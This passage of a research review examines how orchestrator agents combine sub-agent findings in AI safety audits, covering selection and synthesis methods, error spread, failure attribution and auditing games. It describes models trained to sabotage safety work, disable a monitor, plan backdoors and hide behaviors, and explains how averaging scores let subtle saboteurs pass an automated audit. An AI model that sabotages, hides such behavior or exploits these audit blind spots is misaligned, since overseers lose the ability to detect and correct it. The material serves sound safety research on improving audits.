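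Net gain gives right and wrong reversals equal weight, which is reasonable for quiz questions but not for hazards. Suppose that in each of the 686 splits, the minority had reported a hazard and the majority had found none. Every right reversal would then prevent a miss, and every wrong one would cause a false alarm. The judge makes 31 more right reversals than Minority Sentinel and 85 more wrong ones, so it would be the better choice if a miss were more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss were more than about four times as harmful, always siding with the minority would beat both, although reviewers would face 511 false alarms. The method with the best benchmark accuracy may therefore be the wrong one for an audit.

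### How good a selector has to be

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, ask when a team of different models beats the best model working alone. Let $M$ be the average quality of the team's candidates, and $O$ the average quality of the best candidate in each set. A selector that picks at random gets $M$, and a perfect one gets $O$. If a real selector's choices have an average quality of $Q$, its selector quality is

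$$s = \frac{Q - M}{O - M},$$

which is 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect choice. Rearranging gives $Q = sO + (1-s)M$. If the best model alone has average quality $\mu$, somewhere between $M$ and $O$, then the team is better when

$$sO + (1-s)M > \mu, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}.$$

Suppose three auditors write reports that score 60 out of 100 on average, while the best of the three reports on each task averages 85. The strongest auditor working alone averages 70. The threshold is then $s^* = (70-60)/(85-60) = 0.4$. A selector with $s = 0.2$ produces an average of 65, so the company would do better to use the strongest auditor alone. With $s = 0.7$, the average is 77.5, which beats the strongest auditor. The researchers estimated a threshold of about 0.57 for their own team from a pilot study with eight tasks.

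In the main experiment, teams of three models did 42 open-ended tasks, such as reviewing code, drafting policy and summarizing reports. Judges compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than the single answer. Because the judges who selected the winning candidates also scored the results, the researchers repeated the scoring with two judges who had played no part in the selection.

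| Team and rule | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Same team; the three models vote for the best candidate | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Same team; one model writes a synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus; judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Claude Haiku; judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |

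The order of the first three rows stayed the same, but the differences between them shrank a lot. The paper says win rates fell by 53% to 67%, but those figures match the drop in the gaps between conditions. Selection's lead over voting fell by 67% and its lead over synthesis by 53%. The independent scores are uncertain, because the researchers left out a third independent judge that rated almost every comparison a tie. Including it would lower selection's win rate to exactly 0.5. The original judges also agreed with each other little more than chance on the main team's outputs, so it is unclear how far they were measuring the same quality.

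Synthesis may also have done poorly because Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote every synthesis, and the judges compared its text with an answer from Opus. Selection kept the stronger models' original text. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume in their model that blending has a selector quality of about zero, but the experiment can't separate the effect of blending from the effect of which model wrote the text.

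The last row is surprising because a weaker member lowers $M$, which raises $s^*$ if nothing else changes. The researchers suggest that a weak candidate makes the best one easier to recognize, which would raise $s$. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the swap also changed the mix of model families, so the result gives little reason to add a poor auditor to a team.

### When rewriting beats selecting

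Other studies find that synthesis does better than selection, especially when the agent writing the synthesis can consult the original work. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents on the same research task and gave their full records to another agent, AggAgent. It starts with the eight final answers, then searches the records for evidence on the points where the answers differ and reads selected passages. AggAgent had the highest average score with all three model families tested, beating the next-best method by 2.4 to 5.3 points.

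The score of a combined answer depends heavily on what the model writing it has access to. On hard medical questions that call for long answers, a single run of GLM-4.7-Flash scored 8.7. Combining the final answers from eight runs scored 15.7, while combining summaries of the eight runs' records scored only 7.4. AggAgent scored 28.0 and added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 41% for summarizing.

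When Lee, Yen and colleagues made AggAgent pick the best run instead of writing a new answer, it did about as well on some search tasks, where a run tends to be clearly right or wrong. It did much worse on research reports, because different runs had found different useful things and it had to discard all but one run. An audit report is more like a research report, since one sub-agent may find the disabled monitor and another may find a misleading message about it to the engineer.

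Synthesis can also produce a right answer that no candidate contained, which selection can't do. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the synthesized answer differed from the majority's on 5% to 7% of questions and was right in 82% to 86% of those cases. But the gain can be small. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), having judges read whole traces solved seven more puzzles than majority voting, all cases where only a minority of candidates were correct. Letting the judges write a new solution added only one more. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a "synthesis" often just copies one of its inputs.

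Letting an orchestrator write something new is also risky. If one sub-agent reports that the model disabled the safety monitor and another reports that it made a routine memory fix, the orchestrator could write that the model "fixed a memory problem, with some loss of monitoring coverage". Neither sub-agent reported that, it understates the more important finding, and readers couldn't tell that the reports had conflicted. Zhang found that existing methods for training orchestrators to combine results rely on such model-written summaries, and that none explicitly represents how uncertain each sub-agent's claim is.

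### Rules written as code

A fixed program can merge the findings instead, using a rule that anyone can read in advance. *OptArgus* (2026) describes such a program in a system that looks for errors in mathematical models written by AI. Each specialist agent reports the faulty element, the type of error, a support score and the evidence. The program then merges duplicates, removes warnings that follow from others and ranks the rest by criteria such as support and severity. The researchers fixed this order before the final tests.

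Code can also prevent an orchestrator from contradicting its own findings. In *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, a model judges whether an agent followed the required process. If the judge finds any individual failure, the program sets the overall verdict to a failure, whatever the judge wrote. A separate rule check must also pass. The same override would stop an orchestrator from listing a disabled monitor in its findings and still concluding "no concerns". As the paper notes, the override doesn't show that the findings are correct.

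The rule for combining results can matter as much as the choice of model. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests systems that detect made-up citations, kept the databases and matching method the same and changed only how the program combined the lookups, which changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of about fifteen.

Some systems described as deterministic still leave the decision to a language model. In *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026), a model splits each question into three sub-questions, and three agents each write an analysis of about 500 words. Another model then reads the analyses and gives the final answer. The order of steps and the choice of agents follow fixed rules, but the final answer depends on a model's judgment and can differ from all three agents' answers.

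| Question set (300 questions each) | Best single model | Majority vote | ORCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, 4 options) | 76.7% | 74.0% | 81.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, 10 options) | 55.7% | 50.7% | 73.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0% | 39.7% | 94.0% |

These figures don't show that merging is better than voting. The voting agents returned only an answer, while ORCH's agents wrote out their analysis first. On GSM8K, the single models took about one second per question and ORCH took eleven. Much of the gap probably comes from letting the models reason. A fair test would compare merging with a vote among agents that had written the same analyses.

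ORCH also shows how a fixed rule can hide a gap in the evidence. If an agent fails, the program logs the failure and merges only the other two agents' outputs. This slightly lowers accuracy on a quiz, but in an audit the missing analysis could be the only one that covered the safety monitor, so the program should put the failure in the final report. Zhou and Chan say that ORCH shouldn't replace expert judgment in safety-critical work.

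### Findings that are both true

Nearly all the accuracy figures above come from questions with one right answer, but many conflicts between safety findings don't have one. For example, "the service no longer crashes" and "the monitor no longer detects deception" can both be correct. If they are, a rule that chooses between them will discard a true finding.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applied four kinds of check to the same agent runs, including one for broken rules and one for failure at the task. Pairs of checks gave different verdicts on 20% to 57% of runs. Different verdicts can both be correct, because an agent that completes its task by breaking a rule passes one check and fails another. Of the 407 runs flagged by at least one check, 113 were flagged by only one. Some of those flags may be unimportant, but a majority vote among the four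 checks would clear all 113 runs without anyone looking at them.

AgentAuditor's method would also need changes before it could work on an audit. It relies on the agents solving the same problem from the same information, so that a fork marks a disagreement. Auditors' paths fork at the first step, when one opens the monitor's code and another starts a conversation with the model. Neither has made a mistake, and comparing those two steps doesn't help determine whether the model is a saboteur. The method fits better when two sub-agents have read the same code and interpret it differently. AgentAuditor could then compare "returns empty lists as placeholders" with "returns empty lists, so the monitor matches nothing", ideally with access to the code.

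Training is also harder to transfer, because AgentAuditor and Minority Sentinel learned from thousands of questions or hundreds of splits with known answers, and few companies have hundreds of confirmed cases of sabotage.

A more suitable procedure would probably use different rules for different steps. The orchestrator would break the reports into separate claims and keep all the compatible ones, each with its source. It would send only real contradictions to a judge that can open the underlying files. Ordinary code would then compute the release decision from the remaining claims and their severity, so that a well-written summary couldn't override a serious finding. The studies above give some support for each step, but none tested the whole procedure on safety findings. The procedure would also still depend on a model to recognize which claims contradict each other.

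## How one agent's error spreads through the pipeline

One sub-agent's error may already have influenced other sub-agents by the time the orchestrator combines their findings. An orchestrator that works in rounds uses earlier reports to plan each later round, so a mistake in the first round can determine what later sub-agents look for and how they interpret what they see.

### From a tool's output to the final report

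*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a simple case. A team of agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The code it ran gave the correct answer, Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer.

A misreading can do more damage in an audit, where later work builds on it. Suppose a sub-agent feeds the disabled safety monitor 50 deceptive transcripts to see whether it raises alarms. The program prints "50 processed, 0 flagged, 0 errors", which means that the monitor missed all of them. The mistake could then spread in four steps:

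1. The sub-agent sees "0 errors" and reports that the monitor handled all 50 transcripts correctly.
2. The orchestrator writes "the monitor works" in its plan and moves on to other questions.
3. It tells a second sub-agent that the monitor works and asks whether the model has ever set it off. The second sub-agent finds an empty alert log and reports that the model has behaved well.
4. The orchestrator writes in the final report that two separate checks found nothing wrong.

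The empty log is evidence against the first finding, even though it seems to support it, because a working monitor would have logged 50 alerts from the test. The second sub-agent could have caught this if the orchestrator had mentioned the test in its assignment. A rule for resolving conflicts wouldn't help, because the two findings agree.

The error is easiest to catch at the start, where ordinary code could compare the number of transcripts flagged with the 50 expected. The orchestrator could catch it one step later if the sub-agent's report included that number, though sub-agents often omit such details. Once "the monitor works" is in the plan, later sub-agents receive it as background, and one of them would have to question it even though no agent is still investigating it. A reader of the final report would have to trace both findings back to the original outputs.

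*MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without a clear error signal, so a harness that looks only for crashes would miss a case like this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which agents working in sequence produced a confident probability without checking that earlier stages had supplied substantive evidence.

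### How the risk grows with the number of sub-tasks

A simple model shows how much an orchestrator's checking can help. Suppose an investigation has $m$ sub-tasks, a sub-agent gets each one wrong with probability $p$, and the orchestrator detects and fixes a wrong result with probability $d$. (Here $d$ refers to errors in the sub-agents' work, not to sabotage.) An error then gets through on any one sub-task with probability $p(1-d)$. If a single uncaught error is enough to spoil the report, the pipeline fails with probability

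$$1-\big(1-p(1-d)\big)^m.$$

The table uses a 5% error rate for the sub-agents.

| Share of errors the orchestrator catches ($d$) | Failure rate with 10 sub-tasks | Failure rate with 30 sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% |
| 50% | 22% | 53% |
| 75% | 12% | 31% |
| 90% | 5% | 14% |

Detection rates may be low in practice. In the due-diligence study by Zhang and colleagues, orchestrators flagged only 17% of the conflicts that reached them from different contributors. At that rate, a pipeline with ten sub-tasks would fail 35% of the time, hardly better than with no checking.

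The formula assumes that errors on different sub-tasks are independent. If errors tend to occur together, fewer investigations contain one, but each affected investigation contains more of them on average. In the extreme case where all ten sub-agents are right or wrong together, without checking, only 5% of investigations go wrong instead of 40%. However, the orchestrator would find those errors harder to detect, because no sub-agent would contradict another.

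It also assumes the orchestrator's misses are independent of each other, which matters most when adding a second check. If the second check also catches 75% of errors and its misses are unrelated to the first's, the failure rate with ten sub-tasks falls from 12% to 3%. If both checks miss the same errors, the rate stays at 12%.

This model assumes the orchestrator never damages correct work, which understates the risk. If the orchestrator had even a 1% chance of replacing a correct finding with a wrong one, the 12% would rise to 20%. But the model also treats every uncaught error as fatal, which overstates the risk because many mistakes in an audit wouldn't change the verdict.

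The formula's biggest weakness is that it assumes errors don't spread. The second sub-agent in the monitor example had much more than a 5% chance of being wrong, because the orchestrator had given it a false premise. The formula therefore works better for sub-agents that run in parallel than for an investigation in which each round builds on the last.

### Two meanings of "error amplification"

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, who compared the four kinds of agent team, also measured how errors spread. In a study first published in December 2025, they tested 260 configurations, using nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements (a single agent and the four kinds of team). They report two quite different figures as "error amplification".

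The first measure, taken from the agents' execution traces, shows errors growing 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4-fold in centralized teams, which have an orchestrator. The second measure is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails, which the paper puts at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The paper defines the measure behind the 17.2 figure as the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the traces. Parts of the paper instead describe the figure as individual mistakes cascading into the final output. It can't be a ratio of wrong answers, because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, and a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

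The task-level figure is the relevant one for trust in a verdict because it counts wrong final results. The last column below is calculated from the average success rates, and most of its values are slightly below the paper's stated range.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
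| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

On average, a team with an orchestrator was about as reliable as one agent working alone. It did better than the independent team, but that team never compared its outputs. The result therefore shows that some checking is better than none, but gives little evidence of how well the orchestrators checked. The trace-level figure didn't significantly predict success after the researchers controlled for other factors ($p = 0.658$). However, they used one fixed value per arrangement, so its effect would be hard to separate from other differences between arrangements.

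The averages combine tasks with very different results. Centralized teams failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent on financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate questions, but 1.66 times as often on a planning game in which each step depends on the last. An audit could resemble either, depending on whether the orchestrator can divide it into questions that can be answered independently.

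Orchestrators seemed to reduce some errors that matter when findings conflict. Agents in centralized teams contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents. They overlooked established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on a web-browsing benchmark. In all three model families, centralized teams did better with strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator than with the reverse. In the formula's terms, lowering $p$ helped more than raising $d$. This is only one benchmark, but the result suggests that a company shouldn't use weak sub-agents and rely on a strong orchestrator to catch their mistakes.

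### Where teams go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced an early catalog of these failures, called MAST. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys the task's instructions.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent withholds information or ignores what another agent told it.
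- **Verification:** for example, an agent stops too early or approves a wrong result.

The catalog comes from seven agent frameworks running models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Its observation that the agents responsible for checking often did so superficially is less dated, as is its finding that adding a high-level check improved results by 15.6%.

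Poor verification remains a problem in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents' investigations and found that approving a wrong result distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, it occurred in 83% and 43%. The high rates in failed runs are unsurprising, since runs often fail because a wrong answer was accepted. The 43% is more worrying, because many of Kimi K2's successful runs also contained a bad check that happened not to make them fail.

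Some failures come from ordinary software bugs. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) found 944 reports about multi-agent systems among 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 open-source projects. The largest category was orchestration and execution (22.0%), followed by memory and shared state (14.7%). Within these two categories, the most common problems were failed coordination or handoffs (62 reports), lost context (42), and steps running in the wrong order (40).

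Several of the bugs could hide a hazard even if every agent worked correctly. In one project, the software didn't combine updates from parallel agents correctly, so some agents' contributions were missing from the final state. In another, a chain of agents stopped after the first one. If the harness lost the only report of sabotage, the orchestrator would receive four clean reports and no conflict. Ordinary code can prevent this by counting the reports and stopping the pipeline when one is missing.

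These percentages are based on what developers reported up to November 2025 and don't measure how often systems fail in use. They probably understate silent errors, because developers are more likely to report a workflow that hangs than a wrong conclusion that looks right.

### When checking is nobody's job

An orchestrated team may also miss an error because no agent sees checking the whole result as its job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this as diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders who each leave a problem to someone else. They compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same Claude model. In the team, a project manager divided up the work and eight coders each built one part.

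In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program's safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught, which had to be at least 95%, and its average cost could not exceed $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

For the three most capable models, teams scored far lower than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. The second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there (3 points), while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave, and neither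 does testing the team on a different task.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though nine agents had the chance to. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away, or left it to another agent.

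The researchers then tried several changes to the team. For each change, they estimated the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team across the five models, and how much of that gain remained after controlling for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Compared with the ordinary team | Gain in safety score (points) | Gain left after controlling for the three behaviors | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
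| A single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| A group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| A safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| A safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| A safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The project manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and allowed to change any file. Teams with a lead tested, noticed and fixed problems about as often as single agents did. The safety document was a set of requirements that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. It didn't increase testing, but seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of the five models, and only the lead and document together reliably brought the sepsis teams up to the level of single agents.

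Several similar-sounding changes did not work reliably. The researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, added reviewers, and told the reviewers to look for safety problems. They also made the project manager responsible for handling any safety concern a coder raised. The project manager is an orchestrator, so telling an orchestrator that it is responsible for safety may not be enough. Coders who never test the complete program may have few concerns to report to the project manager.

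The evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap is good but not conclusive. The model that read the transcripts was given each run's outcome beforehand. It had to quote evidence for every label, but seeing the outcomes could still have made the link look stronger than it was. In the recommender task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study used only Claude models, and its agents were building software rather than auditing it. Part of the higher safety score reflects a choice to treat more patients at greater cost.

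Still, an audit divides work in much the same way. One sub-agent checks whether the service still crashes and another reads the code that loads the patterns, but neither has to check whether the monitor still detects deception. The orchestrator could assign that question to one sub-agent and give it access to all the files and reports.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a bad verdict, a company would want to know which agent went wrong. Researchers call identifying that agent and its mistake failure attribution. The usual target is the earliest decisive error, the first error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Agent accuracy is how often a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it finds the exact step.

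Early attempts to trace failures to their source had poor results. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), GPT-4o read complete logs from hand-built agent systems and correctly identified the agent that caused the failure 54% of the time, but the step where it erred only 4% of the time.

Newer methods look at how agents use each other's work. Guo and colleagues use Jev, the decision model from the earlier study of judges, to estimate which previous steps each step relied on. For the most likely sources, Jev then judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one, or repaired it. These distinctions matter in the presidents example, where the agent that misread the output is to blame, not those that repeated the mistake. Finally, Jev uses the whole log and these judgments to pick the decisive step.

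Across 1,228 failed runs in five sets of logs, the method averaged 66.8% agent accuracy and 57.6% step accuracy, with each set weighted equally.

| Source of the failed runs | How the errors arose | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Naturally | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Teams that an algorithm assembled | Naturally | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Researchers inserted them | 84.0% | 80.9% |
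| DyLAN (agents debate) | Researchers inserted them | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT (agents work in sequence) | Researchers inserted them | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Magentic-One has an orchestrator, so its two rows are the most relevant here. The method found the exact step in 81% of the runs with inserted errors but only 31% of those with natural ones. The natural set has only 58 logs, but *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar step accuracy on it, 29.3%, for another method using Opus 5. A more capable model may therefore not be enough. Run length could explain part of the difference between the two sets. Among the runs with inserted errors, step accuracy fell from 78.8% when the agents took four to seven steps to 56.1% when they took more.

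Inserted errors can also leave clues that have nothing to do with the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined logs from a text-game agent in which the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. A rule that always chose the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, found the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these logs scored almost 100%, but when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, compared with at most nine points for models without this training.

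In another collection, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that saw only the words of one step at a time. Each was right on 50.3% of the failures overall. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% versus 48.1% for GPT-4.1) but much worse on natural ones (20.0% versus 54.5%). A company choosing an attribution tool should therefore ask how well it does on natural failures.

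Guo and colleagues removed one such clue before testing. In most of the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, a log field showed which step the researchers had changed. They also didn't train their method on the logs. These precautions make their 81% more credible, but they don't show that it would hold for natural errors.

All these methods start from a run already known to have failed. An audit that wrongly clears a saboteur looks like a success until the sabotage is discovered. The judgments about how agents used each other's work could in principle be used to check a report before it goes out, but they are weak evidence on natural failures. In the two natural sets, a step that Jev flagged for introducing an error was the decisive one 11.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for steps without any flag. An orchestrator could use such flags to choose which tool outputs to reopen, but it shouldn't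 discard a finding because of a flag.

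## How agent teams have performed in real safety evaluations

Most of the evidence on how well agent teams evaluate AI models comes from auditing games. In these games, one group trains a model to have a known flaw, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Researchers have to plant the flaw themselves to measure how well the audit works. The rest of the evidence comes from real investigations, which have no known correct answer to check findings against, so the only known errors are the ones somebody happened to notice.

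### Combining many investigations

The case for adding an orchestrator starts with Anthropic's July 2025 experiment, in which pooling the work of many investigator agents raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Each agent could chat with the target model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which help show what is happening inside a model. The agents' main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses.

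Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings. If one investigator fixated on a wrong idea, another might have started with a better one.

The gain from 13% to 42% was large, but could probably have been larger. If each investigator succeeds independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is $1-0.87^n$, which is 43% for four investigators and 75% for ten. So a perfect orchestrator would need only about four independent investigators to reach 42%. If there were more than four, either the investigators tended to fail together or the orchestrator passed over some correct answers, and we can't tell which from the two success rates.

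These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, which may have inflated the results.

Another of Anthropic's agents from that time held hundreds of conversations with each target in parallel. It exposed seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. It was still unclear whether an automated summary could replace that person.

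### The saboteur audit

In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues published a blind test of this. All five of their models, including the one that disabled the safety monitor, were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. To make a saboteur, they told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its responses, and trained a copy on those responses with the instructions removed. They trained two saboteurs on responses meant to be subtle, and gave one of these two further training on invented documents that supplied a motive. They trained the third on responses meant to do as much damage as possible. All three sabotaged openly at least some of the time, and none was trained to hide it from auditors.

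An automated agent called Petri tested the models. It turns a short instruction into a scenario, plays the scenario out with the target model and scores the transcript. Using the same settings as for a real release, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, apparently per model, from about 700 instructions. It then calculated each model's average scores and wrote a summary report.

| Stage of the audit | The most destructive saboteur | The two subtler saboteurs |
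|---|---|---|
| Summaries and scores of individual transcripts | Almost always flagged the sabotage | Almost always flagged the sabotage |
| Average scores | Clearly higher than for the harmless models | Not clearly different from the harmless models |
| Summary report | Included clear examples of sabotage | Did not flag the model as a saboteur |
| Human auditor | More than 97% sure | More than 97% sure |

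The automated audit caught one of the three saboteurs. It had found and correctly labeled the evidence against all three, but that evidence disappeared when Petri combined the transcripts.

The human auditor was Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real release audits. Bowman identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed, mainly by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Random guessing would label five models correctly one time in 32, so the perfect score alone is only moderately strong evidence. The transcripts are better evidence, because Bowman found several examples of open sabotage by each saboteur. Bowman gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur, though some warning signs would have needed follow-up in a real audit.

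### How averaging hides a few bad transcripts

Suppose that Petri scores misbehavior from 1 to 10 and that an ordinary transcript scores 2. If $k$ of a model's $N$ transcripts show sabotage and score 10 instead, the average rises by

$$\frac{k\,(10-2)}{N}.$$

Ten such transcripts among 2,100 would raise the average from 2.00 to 2.04. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two equally safe models' averages would have a standard error of about 0.06, so the effect of the ten transcripts could not be distinguished from chance. It would take about 130 of them to raise the average by half a point. Even if the 2,100 transcripts were split among all five models, with 420 each, ten bad ones would raise a model's average by only 0.19.

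Running more tests doesn't solve this. If a model commits sabotage in 0.5% of transcripts, its average score rises by 0.04 no matter how many transcripts there are. A larger sample reduces the noise, but two models' averages can still differ by more than 0.04 because one model is generally more erratic. More tests do help a person who reads the highest-scoring transcripts, because ten times as many tests would produce about 100 incriminating transcripts instead of ten.

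Transcripts still need to be read after they are ranked by score. The harmless models also produced some alarming transcripts, including the false monitoring report, so a rule that automatically classified any model with a very high score as harmful could have misclassified them. Bowman also found many incriminating transcripts through high scores for bizarre behavior, which isn't an obvious place to look for sabotage.

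The written report could have mentioned a single transcript out of thousands, so averaging doesn't explain its failure. Treutlein and colleagues say only that the transcript summaries didn't carry over correctly into the overall summary. Many of the other transcripts showed general misbehavior, so the model that wrote the report may not have treated the clear sabotage as exceptional.

### How far the result applies

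Treutlein and colleagues point out that the comparison was unusually hard because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. If the auditors had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5, they could have identified all three from average scores alone. That is reassuring for audits that use a released model as the baseline.

But the two harmless models also scored much higher than the released one, so the same comparison would have flagged them too. The averages seem to have measured how erratic a model was in general. A sabotaging model that behaved normally in all but a few cases might not stand out against any baseline, and nobody has yet run this audit on such a model.

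The auditor also had more chances to catch the saboteurs because they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Bowman still missed some evidence. When someone gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's work.

Subtler sabotage, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work, could be detected only from the model's average performance across many tasks, because each transcript would look like an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't seen their auditing agents do this kind of investigation well. An orchestrator can miss rare open sabotage if it looks only at averages, or a small but constant loss of quality if it looks only at the worst transcripts.

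### Evidence that agents don't use

The individual transcripts in the saboteur audit contained plain evidence, but investigators often have to work from hints. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this, using 56 target models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, cheating on impossible programming problems, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors.

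The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on each target. The table shows five of the sets.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
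|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written by the investigator | About 35% |
| The same tool, with another model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri transcripts, with the full transcripts available | 30.9% |
| A version of the target adjusted toward honesty | 22.3% |

The second and third rows use the same basic technique. It can reveal a great deal, but the investigator never used the plain version in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can produce good evidence but not make the agent more successful.

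They suggest two other causes besides neglect. A tool can distract the agent with false leads. For example, the targets adjusted toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent may also draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and although the Petri summaries described this directly, investigators took it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

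The Petri row describes the situation closest to an orchestrator's, because the investigator received another agent's findings and could check them itself. It checked less when it read the summaries, questioning the target about a third as often as in runs without them. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas taken from them.

The summaries helped with some behaviors and hurt with others. The investigator discovered that a target gave in to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it discovered a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. An orchestrator could get most of the benefit of both approaches by running one investigator with the summaries and one without, and keeping both lists of guesses. For each behavior, this would work at least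 as often as the better of the two investigators.

The drawback would be more false alarms. An AuditBench run can count as successful with nine wrong guesses, and the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone could identify the right one. In a real audit, an orchestrator with 20 guesses from two investigators would still have most of its work to do in figuring out which, if any, were right.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. An evaluator who measured detection rates on the easy type would therefore put far too much trust in a clean report on a model of the hard type. It isn't known which type a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

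All the main results come from one small investigator and targets built on one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. A stronger investigator would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But the planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training.

### A search with peer review and an arbiter

In a vulnerability search that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 45 agents received the same instruction to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then accepted only the submissions it judged both new and valid.

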